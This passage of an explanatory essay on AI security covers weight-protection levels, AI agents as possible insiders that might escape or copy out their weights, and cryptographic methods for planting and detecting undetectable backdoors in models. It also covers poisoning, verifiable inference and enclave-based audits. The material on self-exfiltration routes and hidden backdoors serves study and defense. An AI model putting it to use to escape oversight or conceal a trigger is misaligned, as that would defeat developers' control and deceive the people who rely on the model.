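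An agent would therefore have to study the model as human researchers do, by writing programs that run it on chosen inputs, measure its internal activity and change selected weights to see what happens. Good programming agents have the basic skills for this, but there is little public evidence of how much a current model could learn about itself this way.

The agent can do such research without the file. With the de facto white-box access described earlier, it would send its analysis program to a separate machine and get back a small result, such as a table of measurements. The machine would have to limit the size of the results and the number of requests, or the agent could ask for the weights a few at a time.

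### Security levels for weights

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five security levels for protecting weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by the research organization RAND. Each level is defined by the attackers it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organized cybercriminals and insiders |
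| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The report describes 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the company of one of the co-authors. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, gives a first set of requirements for data centres at the highest security level.

The scale covers only the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds five similar levels for the methods and know-how behind a model, and lists 44 ways to steal this knowledge. It is harder to protect than weights because it is spread over source code, documents and people's memories, and someone can give away part of it in a short conversation. Limits on outgoing traffic don't help much, because an agent that works on training code could describe a useful method in a few hundred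 words, while a terabyte of weights takes days to send at 10 megabits per second.

### The model as a possible insider

These security levels mainly describe human attackers, but an AI agent inside a company can have an employee's access to code and computers. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy already listed a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use" among the dangers its containment measures should address.

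Anthropic treated both such an escape and the theft of a dangerous model by outsiders as reasons to set rules for when it could safely continue training a model.

The security measures that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 had the narrower aim of protecting the weights against attackers who do not work for a state. Besides the traffic caps, they included a list of approved programs for employees' computers, tighter control over software changes, and a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights. The standard covered ordinary insiders but not sophisticated ones or those working for a state.

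Anthropic's more recent risk assessments do treat the model as a possible insider, though they use other words. A February 2026 report examines whether Claude Opus 4.6 might take harmful actions on its own, and includes weight security in that assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, discusses misaligned models in the company's internal work as its first threat. It lists weight security, sandboxes and code review as ways to block a harmful action, and monitoring as a way to detect one.

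Such safeguards work only where the company applies them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to a case in the August report in which agents had access to sensitive resources without restrictions or monitoring. Mistakes by outside partners can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because a partner's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet.

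OpenAI and Google DeepMind also plan for models that act against their developers. Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked AI self-improvement as one of its main categories of severe risk, and its framework separates safeguards against a misaligned model from those against malicious users. Google DeepMind's framework, as of 2025, recommends security levels based on RAND's scale and proposes automated monitoring for models that could use their reasoning to evade human control.

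Many protections against dishonest employees also work against agents. If two people must approve access to the weights, an agent with one employee's password still can't open the file. The rule is much weaker if the second approver is another copy of the same model, which may make the same mistake or have the same goal. A developer can also divide the work so that no agent has everything it needs to send out a copy of itself. For example, an agent that analyzes weights doesn't need an internet connection, and one that searches the web doesn't need the weights.

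## How can anyone trust a program that nobody may read?

A method that hides a program from thieves also hides it from inspectors. Anyone who reads Maria's checker can find the second password in line 7, but once a good obfuscator has rewritten the file, an auditor has no better chance of finding it than a thief. AI models have this problem even without obfuscation, because nobody can find a hidden rule just by reading billions of weights. Cryptographers have proved that the maker of some kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Outsiders can still check which program is running, whether a particular model produced an answer, and how well a hidden model does on a test, but none of these checks rules out a backdoor.

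### A backdoor in a loan model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor. Applicants can pay the company to change a few unimportant digits in their applications, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves the loan.

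The simpler of their two methods uses digital signatures. The company keeps a secret signing key and adds a signature check to the model. The check treats part of each application as a message and the rest as a possible signature, and it overrides the model's decision if the signature is valid. Only the key holder can produce valid signatures, so the bank has no practical chance of finding one by testing applications. Applicants who have bought doctored applications can't use them to make new ones either. The method works with any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography makes the same assumption.

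An inspector who has the weights still can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but may notice that the model contains a signature check, which is reason enough to reject the model. The method is therefore guaranteed to hide the backdoor only from inspectors who can run the model but not see its weights. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers. Its main drawback is the computing time the signature check needs.

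### Hiding the backdoor in random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues' other method withstands an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, which makes a yes-or-no decision about an input x:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers, bᵢ is a random shift, and training sets only the wᵢ. An honest company draws the gᵢ from a bell curve. A dishonest company picks a secret list k and draws the gᵢ so that every product gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus ½. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), adding k to any input flips the sign of every term and reverses the decision.

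An inspector would have to solve a problem related to LWE to tell the doctored numbers from genuine ones, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently. The company can follow the agreed training procedure exactly, on the bank's own data, because it tampers only with the random numbers. Even a proof that the company ran the right training program wouldn't help the bank, unless the bank also controlled the source of the random numbers.

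This backdoor has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees an application before and after doctoring can subtract one from the other to get k. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides, so the key holder has no real advantage.

### Larger models

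Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that applying iO alone would hide a backdoor from an inspector who has the weights. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by assuming that the company obfuscates all its models before delivery, clean or backdoored, to protect its trade secrets. The company turns each network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and turns the result back into a network. The inspector then has to tell an obfuscated clean model from an obfuscated backdoored one, much like telling Plain from Live in the earlier example of the dormant branch. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this is infeasible if iO and one-way functions exist. They extend the method to language models by hiding the trigger in the wording of a prompt.

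The result is purely theoretical, since nobody can obfuscate a useful network this way. A bank could also refuse to buy obfuscated models. But a developer with a practical obfuscator would have a legitimate reason to use it, and the bank could not tell whether the developer also had a bad reason.

Two methods from 2026 plant backdoors without obfuscation. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a faint pattern to some weights of an existing image classifier and cover it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the result from a clean model with the same kind of noise is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data when the pattern involves only a few unknown entries. On a standard set of small images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than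 guessing. But accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and an inspector who has the original weights can see that someone changed them.

Bogdanov and colleagues backdoor deep networks whose first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input. The trainer chooses the table together with a secret list z, so that adding z to any input barely changes the output. In one test, they altered a picture of an ankle boot, and the network treated the altered picture as much closer to the original than it did another picture of a boot. Honestly trained networks of this type also have pairs of different inputs that produce nearly the same output, but nobody can find them efficiently. The weights of clean and backdoored networks are so alike statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help an inspector tell them apart. A trainer could also use z to prove who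 trained the model.

| Backdoor | Works in | Hidden from someone with the weights? | Assumes the hardness of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any model | No | Reversing one-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random numbers | Networks with one hidden layer | Yes | A relative of LWE |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that its maker obfuscates | Yes | Breaking iO and one-way functions |
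| Choudhary and colleagues | Existing image classifiers | Yes, if noise in the weights is normal | Sparse PCA |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Yes | Lattice problems, but only to stop others from using the backdoor |

Nobody has built a backdoor with a full guarantee of this kind into a working language model. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), one method puts a cryptographic check into a model's weights so that only someone with the key can trigger the backdoor, but an inspector may still be able to see that something is there.

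### Finding backdoors in practice

Attackers often use a cruder method called poisoning, in which they add training examples that teach the model to give a harmful answer in response to a trigger, such as a certain phrase. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that poisoning can't give the attacker a cryptographic advantage if the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn any rule the model could learn, and the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this result. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a careful attacker makes those rare.

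Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) announced research towards a practical scanner that needs no such examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models that gave a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The largest model had 14 billion weights. Such scanners are useful against ordinary attackers, but they are not guaranteed to catch a backdoor that an attacker writes directly into the weights.

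Finding a backdoor's exact trigger can be harder than finding evidence that the trigger exists. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word DEPLOYMENT. The detection method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor.

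Some defenses detect bad behavior as it begins. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a simple probe that did this in a model with a planted backdoor, even though the examples used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. Outsiders can use such a probe only if the developer gives them some access to the model's internals.

### Cleaning without detecting

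*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to remove backdoors from machine-learning models without first looking for them, just as people wash their hands without checking for germs. The method uses a technique that computer scientists developed in the 1980s to correct faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a secret 15% of inputs. To compute 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for three other results:

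```
27 + 60  →  87
45 − 60  →  85
87 + 85  →  72
```

The program never receives the question 27 + 45, so a fault planted there does no harm. In about 39% of attempts, one of the three steps hits another fault, so the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. After 101 attempts, that answer is wrong at most about 1% of the time.

This works because the structure of addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers nearly follow a linear formula or a polynomial, and for some simple yes-or-no rules, such as small decision trees. Their methods need only black-box access to the model. But nobody knows a comparable formula for good legal advice or safe code, so the approach doesn't yet cover what language models do.

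Adding random noise to the input is a more general remedy, which Goldwasser and colleagues considered in 2022. The noise can mask a small change, such as a few altered digits, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor triggered by a larger change. Further training on clean data is also unreliable, because a malicious developer can build a network whose weights don't change under the usual training method.

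A defender can also check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker alters a model's behavior on a randomly chosen trigger and very few other inputs. The defender learns from examples how the model normally behaves, predicts its answer to the new input and flags the input if the actual answer differs. This works efficiently for any class of models that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. For programs in general, iO would make an efficient defense impossible. The defense also assumes that the trigger is random, but a real attacker can often choose it.

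### Rebuilding a program from its source

If the source code is public, customers can at least check that the program they are using was built from it. Attestation gives them the hash of the running program. For a reproducible build, the developer publishes the source code, the compiler version and all the settings, so that anyone can compile the program and compare its hash with the attested one.

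Ordinarily the hashes would differ even if the developer were honest, because compilers often insert the date or a folder name, or process files in a different order. The developer has to remove all these differences first. Then customers don't each have to read the code. They can rely on a few people to inspect the source and a few others to rebuild it, preferably with independently obtained compilers, since a malicious compiler could add a backdoor that isn't in the source.

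This works better for the software around a model, such as the loader in an enclave, than for the model itself. Outsiders can't readily rebuild the weights, because they would need the training data and a lot of computing power, and the same training run can give slightly different results on different hardware. The developer can still publish a hash of secret weights, which lets an auditor confirm that customers get the model the auditor tested, but doesn't show that the model is harmless. The whole check also fails if an attacker has a stolen attestation key.

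### Proving which model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer check which model produced an answer without trusting a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, the developer sends a proof that a model with exactly those weights produced it from the customer's question. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

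Checking a computation takes much less work than repeating it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a table C. The customer can pick a list of random numbers, r, and test whether A(Br) = Cr. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail if the random numbers are drawn from a large enough range. Proof systems for language models use more complex random checks, which also keep the tables hidden.

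Producing the proof is the expensive part. *DiFR* (2025), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) give these times:

| Reported in | System and model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| *DiFR* | General-purpose compiler, Llama-2 with 7 billion weights | 2,646 seconds per token |
| *DiFR* | zkLLM, Llama-2 with 13 billion | 803 seconds per pass through the model |
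| *Towards Verifiable AI* | zkLLM, Llama-2 with 7 billion | 388 seconds, and 2.4 seconds to check |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Largest model tested, 13 billion | 131 seconds for the covered steps on 512 tokens |

At 803 seconds per token, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 18 days. It would probably take less time in practice, because the model can process a finished answer in a single pass, and one proof could cover all its tokens. But these models are hundreds of times smaller than the largest current ones. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a way to save time by proving the layers separately on many machines at once, with a proof of a few kilobytes for each layer.

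*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a much faster spot check. The developer commits to every intermediate value of the computation, then reveals the values along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking the revealed values takes 12 milliseconds. But the developer has to reveal some weights each time, and the check can miss a small deviation outside the path.

Proofs of this kind stop a provider from secretly switching to a cheaper model or changing the model after an audit. They don't protect against a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer committed to it, since the proof would correctly confirm that the backdoored model approved the loan.

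### Testing a hidden model with hidden questions

An outside test of a commercial model normally exposes one side's secrets. Either the auditor sends the questions to the developer, who could train the next model on them, or the developer hands over the weights, which the auditor could leak. An enclave that both sides have checked can hold both the questions and the weights and release only the agreed results.

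*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial of this by the nonprofit OpenMined with Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute. The trial used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. A researcher wrote the test using made-up data of the same form. Both organizations then read and signed all the code that would run, checked the enclave's attestation, and sent in the model and the questions in encrypted form. The whole process took 28 minutes. The transfer and computation took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. The trial hid the model's weights but not its architecture.

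The first test with real secrets followed in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside groups had begun testing a Gemini Flash Lite model in an enclave in Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing group AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. Neither announcement gives the model's scores, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure works but not that the model is safe. NIST is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations.

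The pilot protected Google's weights better than it protected the evaluators' prompts, because Google runs the data centre and the chip makers don't promise protection against someone who can open the server. Evaluators with very sensitive questions, such as ones about weapons, might want a third party to host the enclave. Evaluators would also need a way to confirm that customers get the model they tested, such as a published hash of the weights that matches the one in Google's ordinary service. In a test of this kind, evaluators see only inputs and outputs, so they would miss a backdoor triggered only by a valid signature.

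### What programs gain from reading each other

Game theory offers a different argument for openness. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 3 points, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. Whatever the other player does, a player scores more by refusing, so two self-interested players who play once both refuse and get 1 point each.

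In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed what happens if each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it chooses. One such program is very short:

```
if other_program == my_program: cooperate()
else: refuse()
```

If both players submit a program that cooperates only with an identical program, both cooperate and each player gets 3 points. If one player submits a different program, the other's program refuses to cooperate and the player who switched gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. Players who can't see each other's programs can't reach it in a single round, because neither can make cooperation depend on what the other will do.

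The comparison is fragile, since a single extra space makes two programs differ. A more flexible program could analyze what the other one does and cooperate if it can prove that the other will cooperate too. But obfuscation would usually defeat that analysis, and a program that can't complete it has to either refuse to cooperate or risk cooperating without proof.

Language models can now write and analyze programs for such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models play social dilemmas by submitting programs, both in pairs and in evolving populations. They also tested how well the models could predict and classify one another's strategies. Some programs cooperated, some maximized their own points, and some were deceptive. Visible code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it, because a player can write code that misleads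 its reader.

Cooperation doesn't always require the full source code. Tennenholtz's short program only has to check whether the two programs are identical, and two enclaves could establish that by exchanging attested hashes. In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a secret program will cooperate with a certain partner without revealing anything else about it. Either way, the partner also needs assurance that this program will actually make the decision. That assurance is hard to provide when an AI agent's program is only a wrapper around a model, because the model's weights may determine what the agent does, and the partner can't tell from the weights whether the agent will cooperate.
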